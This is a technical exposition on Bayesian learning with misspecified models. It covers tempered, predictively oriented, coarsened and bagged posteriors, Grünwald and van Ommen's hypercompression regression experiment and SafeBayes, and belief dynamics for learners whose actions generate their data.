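With enough data the prior hardly matters, and the way to minimise an average is to put all the weight on the hypothesis with the smallest loss. The loss of the combined forecast is a different quantity:

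−log [average over q of p(y | θ)]

By Jensen's inequality, the mixture's loss is never larger than the average loss of its hypotheses, and it is strictly smaller if the hypotheses disagree about y. A mixture of individually worse hypotheses can therefore beat the best single hypothesis. Tempering with a fixed η does not help, because multiplying the average loss by a constant leaves its minimiser unchanged.

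In *Learning under Model Misspecification*, Masegosa (2019) turned this observation into a learning method. He proved that the expected loss of the combined forecast is at most the average expected loss minus a term that measures how much the hypotheses disagree. The distribution that minimises this bound predicts at least as well as the best single hypothesis. Masegosa left open exactly when it predicts strictly better.

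One of his illustrations, a linear regression whose assumed noise is too small, is close to the running example. The Bayesian posterior concentrated on the best line, while the new method spread the intercept widely, so the mixture had about as much scatter as the data. He also trained small neural networks on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rewarding disagreement improved the predictions in every task except classification on CIFAR-10, where none of the methods that approximate the posterior with a simple distribution beat a single trained network. The clearest test used ensembles whose members started with identical parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. Only the disagreement term could make the members differ, and these ensembles performed best overall.

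### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues optimise the combined forecast itself instead of a bound on its loss. Their predictively oriented posterior is the distribution q that minimises

−η × Σ log [average over q of p(yᵢ | θ)] + (Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior)

The theorems let η fall roughly as 1/√n and allow measures of forecast accuracy other than the logarithmic score. They assume independent data, a suitable prior, and average scores that converge to their expected values uniformly over all the mixtures. For the logarithmic score, this convergence requires extra restrictions.

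Under these conditions, if the model is true, the new posterior predicts about as well as the Bayesian one, with a difference of at most order log(n)/√n. If some mixture of hypotheses beats the best single hypothesis, the new posterior has strictly lower expected error than Bayes' rule or any tempered version of it once the sample is large enough. If some mixture matches the true distribution exactly, the forecasts converge to that distribution. With the logarithmic score, the forecast's 95% probability regions then contain the next observation 95% of the time in the limit. There is no such guarantee without an exact mixture.

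The running example belongs to the last favourable case. If θ has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 3, and each hypothesis adds noise with variance 1, the mixture is normal with variance 4, which matches the true distribution. But mixing can only add spread, so if the true variance were 0.25, the best mixture would put all its weight on θ = μ and its predictions would still be too wide. Tempering the outcome density with η = 4 would correct this by reducing the variance to 0.25.

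McLatchie and colleagues also tried the method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, predicting redshift from brightness at several wavelengths. The redshifts have a long upper tail that the regression model cannot reproduce. The Bayesian predictive intervals were systematically overconfident at stated levels above 90%, while the new posterior had much better coverage. This is encouraging because the theory does not guarantee calibration for data that no mixture matches exactly.

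### What the predictive approach gives up

The new posterior lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues required. It has no simple rule for updating when another observation arrives, because the value of each hypothesis depends on which others are in the mixture. It also has no explicit formula, so standard sampling algorithms don't apply directly. The 2025 method moves a group of interacting particles, each a value of θ, through the parameter space. McLatchie and colleagues describe this method as computationally demanding and, in its simple form, infeasible for problems with many parameters.

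McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, partly removed this obstacle. For a fixed number m of particles, they derived an explicit joint density that standard samplers can handle. This density scores each group of particles by the accuracy of its average forecast. With m = 1 it reduces to an ordinary tempered posterior. Using a finite group adds a term of order 1/m to their bound on the predictive error. The sampler must explore m copies of the parameter space at once, so the method still requires heavy computation for large models.

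The posterior also loses its usual meaning. In the running example, its standard deviation settles at √3, about 1.7, however much data the analyst collects, even though the average of a million observations would determine μ to within a few thousandths. The spread describes how different values of θ must combine to approximate the distribution of the data, and reading it as uncertainty about the mean would be badly misleading.

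The same caution applies to patterns in the posterior. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 golf putts, with distance as the only input. The new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest may reflect two groups of professional golfers. But with one success or failure per putt, a mixture of two curves affects the data only through the average success rate at each distance. A single curve of a different shape could give the same averages, so we cannot tell from these data whether the two groups exist.

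## Whether beliefs about rival hypotheses settle

An analyst cannot infer from accurate forecasts which of two rival explanations deserves more belief. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and an analyst considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or that it does so with probability 0.6. Both are false and equally far from the truth, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.02 each. The analyst starts with a probability of 1/2 on each. The forecast for the next toss is then exactly right, because the average of 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.5, but updating by Bayes' rule makes it worse.

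### Why the log odds wander

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After any number of tosses,

log odds = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5

where ln 1.5 is about 0.405. Since the coin is fair, this is a random walk: every step is as likely to go up as down, and nothing pulls the odds back towards even.

After 10,000 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100, but a difference of 12 is enough to put more than 99% of the probability on one hypothesis. About 91% of data sets have a difference at least that large. Half of these favour 0.4 and half favour 0.6, so two analysts with separate data from the same coin could easily end up nearly certain of opposite conclusions.

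The belief does not settle with more tosses. The random walk keeps returning to zero and eventually goes as far as you like in both directions, so the probability given to the hypothesis of 0.6 comes close to 0 and close to 1 again and again. The belief can still look settled in a single data set, because in half of all sequences of 10,000 tosses, one hypothesis stays ahead throughout the last 5,000.

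Robert Berk's 1966 theorem, the classic result on convergence to the least bad hypothesis, is consistent with this behaviour. It implies only that hypotheses which fit worse than the best lose all their probability. Here both hypotheses tie for the best fit, so the theorem doesn't determine how probability is split between them. In richer models the theorem's conditions can fail, for instance through hypercompression, where a mixture of bad hypotheses predicts better than the best single one.

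Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties cause the same trouble for a long time. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.501, then 0.6 is the better hypothesis, and Bayes' rule will eventually favour it permanently. But after 10,000 tosses, the expected lead of heads over tails is only 20, with a standard deviation of 100. In about 38% of data sets, the worse hypothesis still has a posterior probability above 99%. It takes more than a million tosses before the worse hypothesis leads in fewer than 1% of data sets.

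### Smaller and shrinking learning rates

With η = 0.1, the log odds are a tenth as large, so the analyst needs a lead of 114 to be over 99% sure. About 26% of data sets of 10,000 tosses reach that lead, down from 91%, but after a million tosses the figure is back at 91%. A fixed η only delays the problem, which takes 1/η² times as many tosses to appear. With an even prior, η changes how sure the analyst is but not which hypothesis is ahead.

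The spread of the log odds stays constant only if η shrinks like 1/√n. With η = 1/√n, the log odds have a standard deviation of 0.405 at every sample size, and in about two thirds of data sets the probability of the 0.6 hypothesis lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The analyst can still learn, because a real difference between the hypotheses adds up in proportion to n, which grows faster than η shrinks.

This rule reweights all the old data whenever new data arrive, so it lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues required. An analyst might instead keep the old weights fixed and raise the likelihood of each new toss to a smaller power, say 1/i for the i-th toss. The log odds then converge, but to a random value that depends mostly on the earliest tosses, with the first toss alone accounting for 61% of its variance.

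### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a reason for lowering the learning rate as data accumulate. Ordinary updating conditions on the model having produced exactly the recorded data. Miller and Dunson instead condition on the model having produced data close to those recorded, which makes sense if the model is only roughly right.

In the coin example, let h be the recorded share of heads. Suppose a coin with heads probability θ produced a different sequence, with a share q of heads, and some distortion changed q to h. Miller and Dunson measure the distortion by a Kullback-Leibler divergence and require it to be below a random tolerance drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. A distortion of size d is then acceptable with probability exp(−αd), so a large α means the analyst trusts the model to be nearly exact.

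The plausibility of θ depends on two factors. The probability that θ produces a share q is roughly exp(−n × divergence of q from θ), and the probability that q is close enough to h is exp(−α × divergence of h from q). For small differences, both divergences are proportional to the squared distance, with about the same constant. The value of q that makes the product largest lies between θ and h, and there the product equals

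exp(−[αn/(α + n)] × divergence of h from θ)

The ordinary likelihood is, apart from a constant, exp(−n × the same divergence). Coarsening therefore amounts to tempering with approximately

η = α/(α + n)

When n is much smaller than α, this is close to Bayes' rule. As n grows, it caps the effective sample size at α.

For the coin with α = 100, the log odds are most spread out at n = 100, where η = 1/2. There, about 2% of data sets lead to a probability above 99% for one hypothesis, compared with 27% under Bayes' rule. As n grows further, the spread shrinks towards zero and the probabilities settle at 1/2 each.

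| Learning rate | Fair coin, 10,000 tosses: data sets with over 99% on one hypothesis | Fair coin, 1,000,000 tosses: the same | True probability 0.51, 1,000,000 tosses: typical belief in the better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 1/√n | almost none | almost none | 99.97% |
| 100/(100 + n) | almost none | almost none | 69% |

The last column shows a drawback of coarsening. When the true probability of heads is 0.51, the better hypothesis never gets much more than 69% of the probability, however many tosses there are. Raising α to 1,000 would increase this to 99.97%, but then 1,000 tosses of a fair coin would put over 99% on one hypothesis in about 47% of data sets. The analyst therefore has to choose α based on how small a difference in fit they are willing to take seriously, which they can't determine from the tosses alone.

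Where beliefs settle also depends on the prior. The fair coin gives no net evidence either way, so an analyst who started with 90% on one hypothesis would settle back at 90%. These beliefs are stable only because the data barely affect them.

### Bagged posteriors

Another remedy estimates the instability directly. The analyst draws M observations at random, with replacement, from the n available and computes the ordinary posterior from this sample, then repeats the process about 100 times and averages the posteriors. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) works out how this averaging affects the probabilities of rival models.

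With 10,000 tosses, almost every resample gives nearly all the probability to one hypothesis or the other. A hypothesis's average probability is therefore close to the share of resamples in which it leads. If the original lead was small, resampling often reverses it, so the average is near 1/2. Nearly all resamples agree when the lead was large compared with √n.

Huggins and Miller proved that when two wrong models fit equally well, the Bayesian probability of either one ends up near 0 or near 1, with equal chance, as the number of observations n grows. Bagging averages this probability over bootstrap data sets of size M. With M = n, the bagged probability tends to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so one model gets over 99% in only about 2% of large data sets. If M grows more slowly than n but faster than √n, the bagged probability converges to 1/2. This limit is the same for any prior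 that gives both models some probability, whereas coarsening just brings back the prior.

The theorem also covers near ties. For example, if a coin with a true heads probability of 0.51 is tossed 10,000 times, the better hypothesis has an expected lead of two standard deviations. In the theorem's limit, Bayes' rule puts nearly all the probability on the worse hypothesis in about 1 data set in 50. For the same case, Huggins and Miller report that bagging with M = n gives the better hypothesis less than 10% probability in about 7 data sets in 100,000, but their formula yields about 5 in 10,000. That is still a large improvement over Bayes' rule.

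One test of bagging used a simulated regression with ten correlated predictors. The response depended on the cube of the fifth predictor, but the models were linear and could include at most two predictors. Two wrong models tied for the best fit, one with predictors 2 and 3 and the other with 7 and 8. In large samples, Bayes' rule concentrated the probability on one pair or the other, equally often across 50 data sets. Bagging with M = n spread the probability between them, and smaller values of M gave steadier results and put more weight on predictors 4, 5 and 6. Neither of the tied models includes predictor 5, which generated the data, so stable results are not enough for an analyst looking for causes. When the models could include only one predictor, both methods selected the fifth.

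The test on real data used mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. Biologists infer family trees from such data with a model of how DNA evolves, and different models can produce confident but contradictory trees. For each of five models, Huggins and Miller took the most probable trees that together held 99% of the probability, then measured how much these sets overlapped between models. Under Bayes' rule, the simplest model had no overlap with the others, apart from 0.2% in one case. With bagging, every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. They also split the DNA into two halves and compared the trees from each half with each other and with those from the full data. Bayes' rule often gave little or no overlap, while bagging typically gave between 21% and 56%, though less for the model based on amino acids.

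With M = n, the bagged sets shared only 3 to 11 trees, so their overlap doesn't seem to come from spreading probability over a huge number of trees. For four of the five evolutionary models, bagging also gave substantial probability to the two trees that the most flexible DNA model favoured under Bayes' rule.

When one of the models is true, bagging is more cautious than it needs to be. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time and 100 tosses give 60 heads, Bayes' rule gives the true hypothesis a probability of 99.97%, while bagging with M = n gives it about 97%. In the simulated regressions with a correct model, the results with M = n and M = n^0.95 resembled those from Bayes' rule, but smaller values of M pulled the probabilities towards the prior. Huggins and Miller recommend M = n^0.95 as a default and M = n^0.75 when the model is clearly wrong and data are plentiful. With 10,000 observations,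 M would be about 6,300 and 1,000 respectively. The theory covers only independent observations.

*Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2019) shows that bagging also widens posteriors over parameters. The bagged variance is approximately the sum of the model-based and sandwich variances. In the running example with the wrong noise variance, M = 100 gives 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, slightly more than the correct 0.04, which M = 125 gives exactly. If the model is true, M = n doubles the variance and M = 2n gives the correct variance. The best M for estimating a parameter is therefore at least n, while stable probabilities over models require M below n.

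### When the learner's actions produce the data

In the coin example, the analyst's beliefs had no effect on the tosses. But when a firm sets prices while learning about demand, its beliefs affect its data, because they influence the prices it charges and it sees only how much it sells at those prices. The best-fitting hypothesis can therefore change with the firm's behaviour.

Economists describe where a learner can settle using a concept from Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016). For a single learner, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a way of acting that is optimal given the learner's beliefs, when the learner assigns all probability to the hypotheses that best fit the data those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. But behaviour does not always converge. In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko gave an example of a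 seller who has a wrong model of demand and never settles on a price.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extended Berk's theorem to this setting. After many periods, the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that fit nearly as well as possible, given how often the learner has taken each action so far. They showed that the share of time spent on each action can converge even when the learner keeps switching actions, and found cases where the shares do not converge either.

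A fixed η does not change which hypotheses fit best. So for a learner who takes the action that currently looks best, the equilibria with a single best-fitting hypothesis are the same as under Bayes' rule. Slower updating can change how long the learner takes to reach one of these equilibria, and sometimes which one it reaches.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses Thompson sampling, a common learning method in which the learner draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior in each period and acts as if it were true. With two hypotheses that call for different actions, the outcome depends on which hypothesis the data from each action support.

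If one hypothesis fits the data better whichever action the learner takes, the posterior converges to that hypothesis. If each action produces evidence for the hypothesis under which it is the better choice, the learner eventually settles on one action, and which one depends on chance. If each action produces evidence for the other hypothesis, the beliefs never converge and the learner keeps switching between actions. Dai and colleagues proved that the distribution of beliefs then approaches a fixed distribution spread over all values between 0 and 1. Some safety guarantees for learning agents assume that one hypothesis is true, so they would not cover these cases.

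In a pricing example of the kind they study, a firm thinks its sales at price p are either 12 − p or 8 − p, plus noise with variance 1. The best price is 6 under the high-demand hypothesis and 4 under the low-demand hypothesis. True average sales are 12.5 − 1.5p, so customers are more sensitive to price than either hypothesis allows.

At a price of 6, the firm sells 3.5 units on average. The high-demand hypothesis predicts 6 and the low-demand hypothesis predicts 2, so the low-demand hypothesis fits better and the firm moves towards the low price. At a price of 4, it sells 6.5 units on average. The predictions are now 8 and 4, so the high-demand hypothesis fits better and the firm moves back towards the high price. The firm keeps switching between the two prices forever. Revenue averages 21 at the high price and 26 at the low price, so each period at the high price costs the firm 5 on average.

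Tempering with a fixed η makes beliefs move in smaller steps and become less extreme, but it doesn't reduce the firm's average loss of 2.5 per period. For every fixed positive η, the evidence for the two hypotheses has to balance in the long run, and here it balances only if the firm charges each price half the time. Coarsening would make the beliefs settle at 1/2 each, but Thompson sampling would still draw each price half the time, so the loss would be the same.

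Now suppose true average sales are 7.5 − 0.5p, so customers are less sensitive to price than the firm thinks. At a price of 6 it sells 4.5 units, which supports high demand, and at a price of 4 it sells 5.5, which supports low demand. Revenue is 27 at the high price and 22 at the low one. Starting from an even prior, the firm has a 50% chance of settling on the low price and earning 5 less per period from then on. A smaller η makes the firm try both prices for longer, but the example is symmetric, so the chance of settling on the low price stays at 50%.

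Only extreme coarsening prevents this lock-in. If the firm has charged the high price a share s of the time, the average evidence per period is 2(2s − 1), and after many periods the log odds equal α times that average. An even split is stable only when α is below 1, so that the firm gives its whole sales history less weight than a single observation. With α = 100, the firm locks in much as it would under Bayes' rule.

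Dai and colleagues extend the analysis to more than two hypotheses. Beliefs can stay mixed over all of them permanently only if the evidence from the different actions cancels out. If the directions of the evidence are random and symmetric, the probability that they can cancel is 2^(1−m) for m hypotheses, or 1 in 512 for ten. A learner with many wrong hypotheses will therefore usually discard most of them, although it may still alternate among a few.

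### Averaging the old belief with the new one

Tempering is not the only way to update more slowly. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a learner who computes the Bayesian update after each observation but moves only part of the way towards it:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

The learner's forecast converges to the best mixture of the hypotheses, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, if there are finitely many hypotheses, the observations are independent, and the weight γ falls over time but not so fast that learning stops. In the coin example, the best mixture assigns 1/2 to each hypothesis and gives the correct probability of heads.

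Taking small steps in probability differs from tempering because the two slow learning on different scales. Suppose the learner's probability for the hypothesis 0.6 has reached 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, a head would raise it to 0.931 and a tail would lower it to 0.857. The average of these is 0.894, so a learner who takes small steps in probability drifts back towards 1/2. Tempering acts on log odds, where the same two updates are equal and opposite, so the drift on that scale is zero. Bervoets and colleagues also contrast the two rules, and show that when one hypothesis fits best, raising the likelihood to a power leads to the same final belief as Bayes' rule.

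How fast γ falls greatly affects how quickly the belief settles. With γ = 1/n, an early imbalance in the coin example fades in proportion to n^(−0.04), so halving it takes about 33 million times as many tosses. With γ = 1/√n, which the theorem also allows, the belief is typically within about 0.04 of 1/2 after 10,000 tosses. With a constant γ, the belief never settles completely, but if γ is small, the belief spends most of its time near the best mixture.

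This learner can forecast well without identifying the right hypothesis. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world, in which a signal appears with probability 2/3 in the true state and 1/3 in the other. A learner who has the signal backwards, thinking these probabilities are 1/10 and 9/10, becomes certain of the wrong state under Bayes' rule but ends up with a probability of 7/24, or 29%, on the true state under the averaging rule. If the learner merely exaggerates the signal, thinking the probabilities are 9/10 and 1/10, Bayes' rule leads to certainty about the true state, while the averaging rule stops at 71%. This slower updating helps a learner who misreads the direction of the evidence but holds back one who only overrates its strength, and the learner may not know which mistake it is making.

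## A simulated regression in which Bayes' rule fails and a smaller learning rate repairs it

In the parameter examples so far, Bayes' rule found the best-fitting parameter but gave the wrong uncertainty around it. Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where it puts most of the probability on hypotheses much worse than the best one until the sample is large. This happens even though the best hypothesis gives the right average outcome for every input and the prior favours simple models like it. They first described the experiment in a long technical report in 2014, then in a 2017 article that explains the cause better.

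### The design

The analyst predicts an outcome y from up to 50 covariates, or input variables. Each covariate is an independent standard normal variable, and only the first four matter:

y = 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

The analyst considers 51 nested linear regression models, where model p uses the first p covariates and p runs from 0 to 50. Every model assumes normal noise with the same variance at all inputs. The analyst must learn the coefficients, the noise variance and the right p. The prior gives the model with four covariates about 42 times the probability of the model with fifty, but a uniform prior led to indistinguishable results.

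In the control experiment, the model is correct and the noise variance is 1/40 everywhere. In the wrong-model experiment, each observation independently has a 50% chance of having its outcome and all its covariates set to exactly zero. Otherwise, they follow the equation above with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance is still 1/40, but the variance is no longer constant.

The points at zero seem harmless because they lie exactly on the true regression function. The best-fitting parameter has the right four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40. It is also reliable in Grünwald and van Ommen's sense, because its implied squared error is correct on average across inputs.

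They ran each experiment 30 times and tracked three measures as the sample grew. The first was the expected squared error on new data. The second was the number of covariates in the most probable model, which should be four. The third was the actual squared error divided by the error the posterior predicted, where a ratio above 1 means overconfidence.

### What happened

When the model was correct, Bayes' rule did very well on all three measures. Doubling the number of available covariates to 100 made almost no difference.

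When the model was wrong, Bayes' rule chose models with far too many covariates, was overconfident about its predictions, and had a large squared error. *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, which Grünwald and van Ommen published with the article, puts that error at roughly 0.075 until the sample reached 100, about three times the 0.025 of the best-fitting parameter. Ignoring the covariates and predicting zero every time would have given a lower error, 0.045. Bayes' rule eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 covariates than with 50.

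SafeBayes, which chooses η from the data, found the right number of covariates quickly and predicted well in both experiments. Half of the observations in the wrong-model experiment carry little information, so a good method should need about twice as many to reach the same error, and SafeBayes did. It was slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the model was correct. Having 100 covariates instead of 50 hardly affected it.

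The failure also occurs in a variation with a single input. The true function was zero everywhere, and the analyst fitted 100 points with polynomials of degree up to 50. About half the points lay at the origin, exactly on the true curve. With all the points, Bayes' rule produced a curve that followed the noise. Oddly, it did much better without the points at the origin. SafeBayes did well with all the points, using η of about 0.4.

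### Hypercompression

The points at the origin favour hypotheses with a small noise variance, because the outcome there matches the prediction exactly. But under these hypotheses, the other points are very improbable unless the regression function passes close to them. Dozens of irrelevant covariates make such a fit possible. Hypotheses with small noise variances and many spurious coefficients can therefore have a high likelihood, even though each predicts new data badly.

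A mixture of these hypotheses can still make a good probability forecast. The mixture is narrow at the origin, where the hypotheses agree, and wide elsewhere, where they disagree. The true noise has the same pattern, which no single hypothesis in the model can reproduce.

An idealised calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every hypothesis in the mixture has a noise variance of 1/160. At the origin all the hypotheses predict zero, and elsewhere their predictions are normally distributed around the truth with variance 7/160. The mixture then has variance 1/160 at the origin and 8/160 = 1/20 elsewhere, which matches the variance of the noisy points. The table gives the expected log loss, −log p(y), relative to the best-fitting parameter, so a negative number means a lower loss than that parameter's.

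| Forecast | At the origin | At the noisy points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture | −0.69 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| One hypothesis drawn at random from it | −0.69 | +5.81 | +2.56 |

The mixture predicts better than the best single hypothesis, even though its members are on average much worse than that hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Log loss measures how many bits a code based on a forecast needs to store the data, and the mixture needs fewer bits than should be possible given the best hypothesis in the model.

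Bayes' rule favours such mixtures because a model's log probability for a whole data set is the sum of the log probabilities that its one-step-ahead forecasts give to the observations. Each forecast is a mixture over the model's hypotheses, so a large model gains posterior probability when these mixtures forecast well, even if the individual hypotheses are poor.

The good log scores also follow from a theorem by the statistician Andrew Barron, which holds even when the model is wrong. If the observations are independent and the prior puts enough probability near the best-fitting parameter, the total expected log loss of the Bayesian forecasts is never much higher than that of the best-fitting parameter. In this regression, the excess after n observations is at most about 3 ln n plus a constant, or around 14 plus a constant for 100 observations. The theorem doesn't limit how much lower the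 loss can be, so it is consistent with a posterior full of bad hypotheses whose mixture predicts well.

For a single hypothesis in a linear regression, a low log loss comes with a low squared error. This does not hold for mixtures of hypotheses, which is why the forecasts could have good log scores but a very high squared error. In the experiment, unlike in the idealised example, the posterior's average prediction was also wrong away from the origin. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that an analyst who cares only about log loss should keep η = 1.

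### An event that should almost never happen

Hypercompression would be nearly impossible if the model were correct. Suppose θ generated the data, and compare the probability that the Bayesian mixture gave them with the probability under θ. The average of the ratio

(probability under the mixture)/(probability under θ)

over data sets drawn from θ is at most 1, because the denominator cancels and the numerator sums to one. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches e^K with probability at most e^(−K). So the chance that the mixture's total log loss is lower than θ's by K or more is at most e^(−K). Grünwald calls this the no-hypercompression inequality.

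In the run that Grünwald and van Ommen plotted, the mixture's lead over the best-fitting parameter exceeded 30 after about 90 observations. If that parameter had been true, the probability of such a lead would have been below e^(−30), which is less than 1 in 10 trillion. Most of the lead came from the points at the origin. At other points the mixture was sometimes slightly worse.

An analyst with real data doesn't know the best-fitting parameter, so they can't run this exact check. But they can compare the forecast with the shape that the model allows. In the polynomial example, every hypothesis had constant noise variance, but the variance of the Bayesian forecast depended strongly on the input.

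### When a wrong model is open to this failure

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, than the best single hypothesis, and benign otherwise.

A model is convex if every mixture of its hypotheses is also one of its hypotheses. Misspecification of a convex model is always benign, because mixing its hypotheses can't produce a distribution outside the model. Linear regression isn't convex, although it can look convex because averaging two sets of coefficients gives another set of coefficients. Convexity here concerns mixtures of probability distributions, and an equal mixture of two normal distributions with distant means has two peaks, so it isn't normal.

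Bad misspecification makes the failure possible but not inevitable. The running example is badly misspecified, because a mixture over θ can match the true distribution exactly, yet Bayes' rule still concentrates on the true mean. The example has only one parameter, so the posterior soon becomes too narrow for mixing to matter. The regression has dozens of spare coefficients, which remain uncertain for much longer.

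### Why a small enough learning rate works

The 2017 article contains a neat explanation of what tempering does here. Write p*(x, y) for the true distribution and θ* for the best-fitting parameter, and define a new set of hypotheses:

q(x, y | θ) = p*(x, y) × [p(y | x, θ)/p(y | x, θ*)]^η

At θ = θ* the ratio equals 1, so the new hypothesis is the truth. For other values of θ, the formula defines a proper probability distribution if it sums to 1. A sum below 1 also works, because we can assign the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs. If the sum is at most 1 for every θ, the new hypotheses form a correctly specified model.

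Now apply the ordinary Bayes' rule, with η = 1, to this new model:

posterior ∝ π(θ) × ∏ p*(xᵢ, yᵢ) × [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)/p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ*)]^η

Neither p*(xᵢ, yᵢ) nor p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ*) depends on θ, so both cancel when the posterior is normalized. This leaves π(θ) × ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^η, the tempered posterior of the original wrong model. The analyst can compute it without knowing the truth, and the convergence theorems for correct models apply to it. Hypercompression can't cause the failure here either, because no mixture can be closer to the truth than the truth is.

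The largest η for which the sums stay at or below 1 is the critical learning rate. In the running example with μ = 0, the sum for a given θ works out as

exp[½ηθ²(4η − 1)]

This is at most 1 for every θ exactly when η ≤ 1/4. At η = 1/4, the new hypotheses are normal distributions with mean θ and variance 4, so tempering has replaced the wrong variance with the right one. At η = 1, the sums exceed 1 for every θ other than zero, so the argument gives no guarantee, although Bayes' rule still finds the right mean.

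In the regression, if the noise variance is fixed at its best-fitting value of 1/40, the same calculation gives a critical rate of 1/2. If the variance is instead free to approach zero, no positive η satisfies the condition for every hypothesis, because the probability density at the origin has no upper limit. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the argument still holds, with some modifications, when the critical rate is zero.

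For the earlier coin hypotheses, 0.4 and 0.6, the critical rate is only about 0.01 if the true probability of heads is 0.501. If the coin is fair, this remedy fails because the hypotheses tie and no positive learning rate meets the condition. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed η only delays the instability.

A smaller learning rate also slows convergence. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/(nη), so an analyst who halves η needs about twice as much data to reach the same error. The best η is therefore usually only a little below the critical rate.

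A smaller η generally spreads the posterior out, but in the regression it also moves the centre much closer to the best hypothesis. The data have less weight relative to the prior, so the spurious coefficients shrink towards zero. Although the posterior is wider, most of the hypotheses it covers predict well.

### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

The critical rate depends on the unknown truth. SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, looks for a suitable η by testing several values on the data in sequence:

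1. Choose a grid of learning rates. The regression experiments used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), or about 0.004.
2. For each η, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the observations that came before it.
3. Score this posterior on the new observation by the average over θ of −log p(y | x, θ). This is the expected log loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior.
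4. Add up the scores and choose the η with the smallest total. If several tie, take the largest.

Scoring a random draw from the posterior, rather than the mixture, is essential. In the idealised calculation above, the mixture beat the best-fitting parameter by 0.42 per observation, so a method that scored the mixture would rate the bad posterior too highly. A random draw from that posterior did worse than the best-fitting parameter by 2.56. A random draw has low expected loss only if most of the posterior probability is on hypotheses that are individually good. When the posterior is concentrated, its hypotheses make nearly the same forecast, so the two scores almost agree.

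This also explains why the analyst can't learn η by ordinary Bayesian methods. The natural approach, empirical Bayes, chooses the value that makes the observed data most probable. That amounts to minimising the total log loss of the mixture forecasts, which tends to give a value close to 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen tested empirical Bayes in a second experiment where the analyst always used all 50 covariates. There, the tempered posterior's average coefficients match those from ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, with a penalty of 1/η. Choosing this penalty by empirical Bayes works well in many practical settings, and it gave the best results in the control experiment. In the wrong-model experiment it performed terribly, and putting a prior on η gave essentially the same results. Leave-one-out cross-validation also failed when it used the log loss of the forecasts.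 With squared error it chose an η that gave good predictions, but squared error alone doesn't show whether the posterior is overconfident.

A second version of SafeBayes scores the forecast of a single hypothesis, the one at the posterior mean. That hypothesis belongs to the model, so its forecast can't benefit from mixing either. In the experiment with 50 fixed covariates, this version had the lower squared error but was underconfident. The version that scores random draws estimated its own error more accurately, though it still showed a little of the bad behaviour of Bayes' rule.

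Neither version is designed to correct the coverage of intervals. In the running example with a flat prior, the expected loss of a random draw after i observations is, up to a constant,

½(y − ȳ)² + 1/(2ηi)

where ȳ is the average so far. The first term doesn't depend on η and the second falls as η rises, so SafeBayes would choose 1, the largest value on its grid. Coverage would stay at 67%. Grünwald and van Ommen list valid intervals around the best-fitting parameter as an open problem, and suggest an estimate of the prediction error as a substitute.

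The existing proof for SafeBayes shows only that the average of the posteriors from all stages of learning concentrates on the best-fitting parameter. It also assumes a fixed limit on how many times more probable one hypothesis can make an outcome than another does. Normal regression has no such limit, so the proof does not cover it. The η that SafeBayes chooses can depend on the order of the data, even when the order means nothing. SafeBayes is one of several methods for choosing η, and *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison in which no method resolved severe misspecification in every case.

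### Generalized linear models and real data

In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) asked how far the explanation extends. In generalized linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression, the average outcome is a function of a weighted sum of the inputs.

The central condition requires the sums above to stay at or below 1. Grünwald and Mehta proved that if it holds at a learning rate η̄, the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter for every smaller η. Their bound on the expected squared distance contains the factor η/(η̄ − η), which equals 1 at η = η̄/2 and grows without limit as η approaches η̄. This distance is fairly weak, but de Heide and colleagues show that similar bounds hold for the excess log loss.

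For a one-parameter exponential family, they prove that the condition fails whenever η exceeds

(outcome variance under the best-fitting hypothesis)/(true outcome variance)

Slightly below this ratio, it holds for all hypotheses close enough to the best one if extreme outcomes are exponentially rare. The ratio equals V/Λ, the learning rate that gave intervals correct coverage in large samples. Coverage requires that exact rate, but concentration requires only a rate below the critical one.

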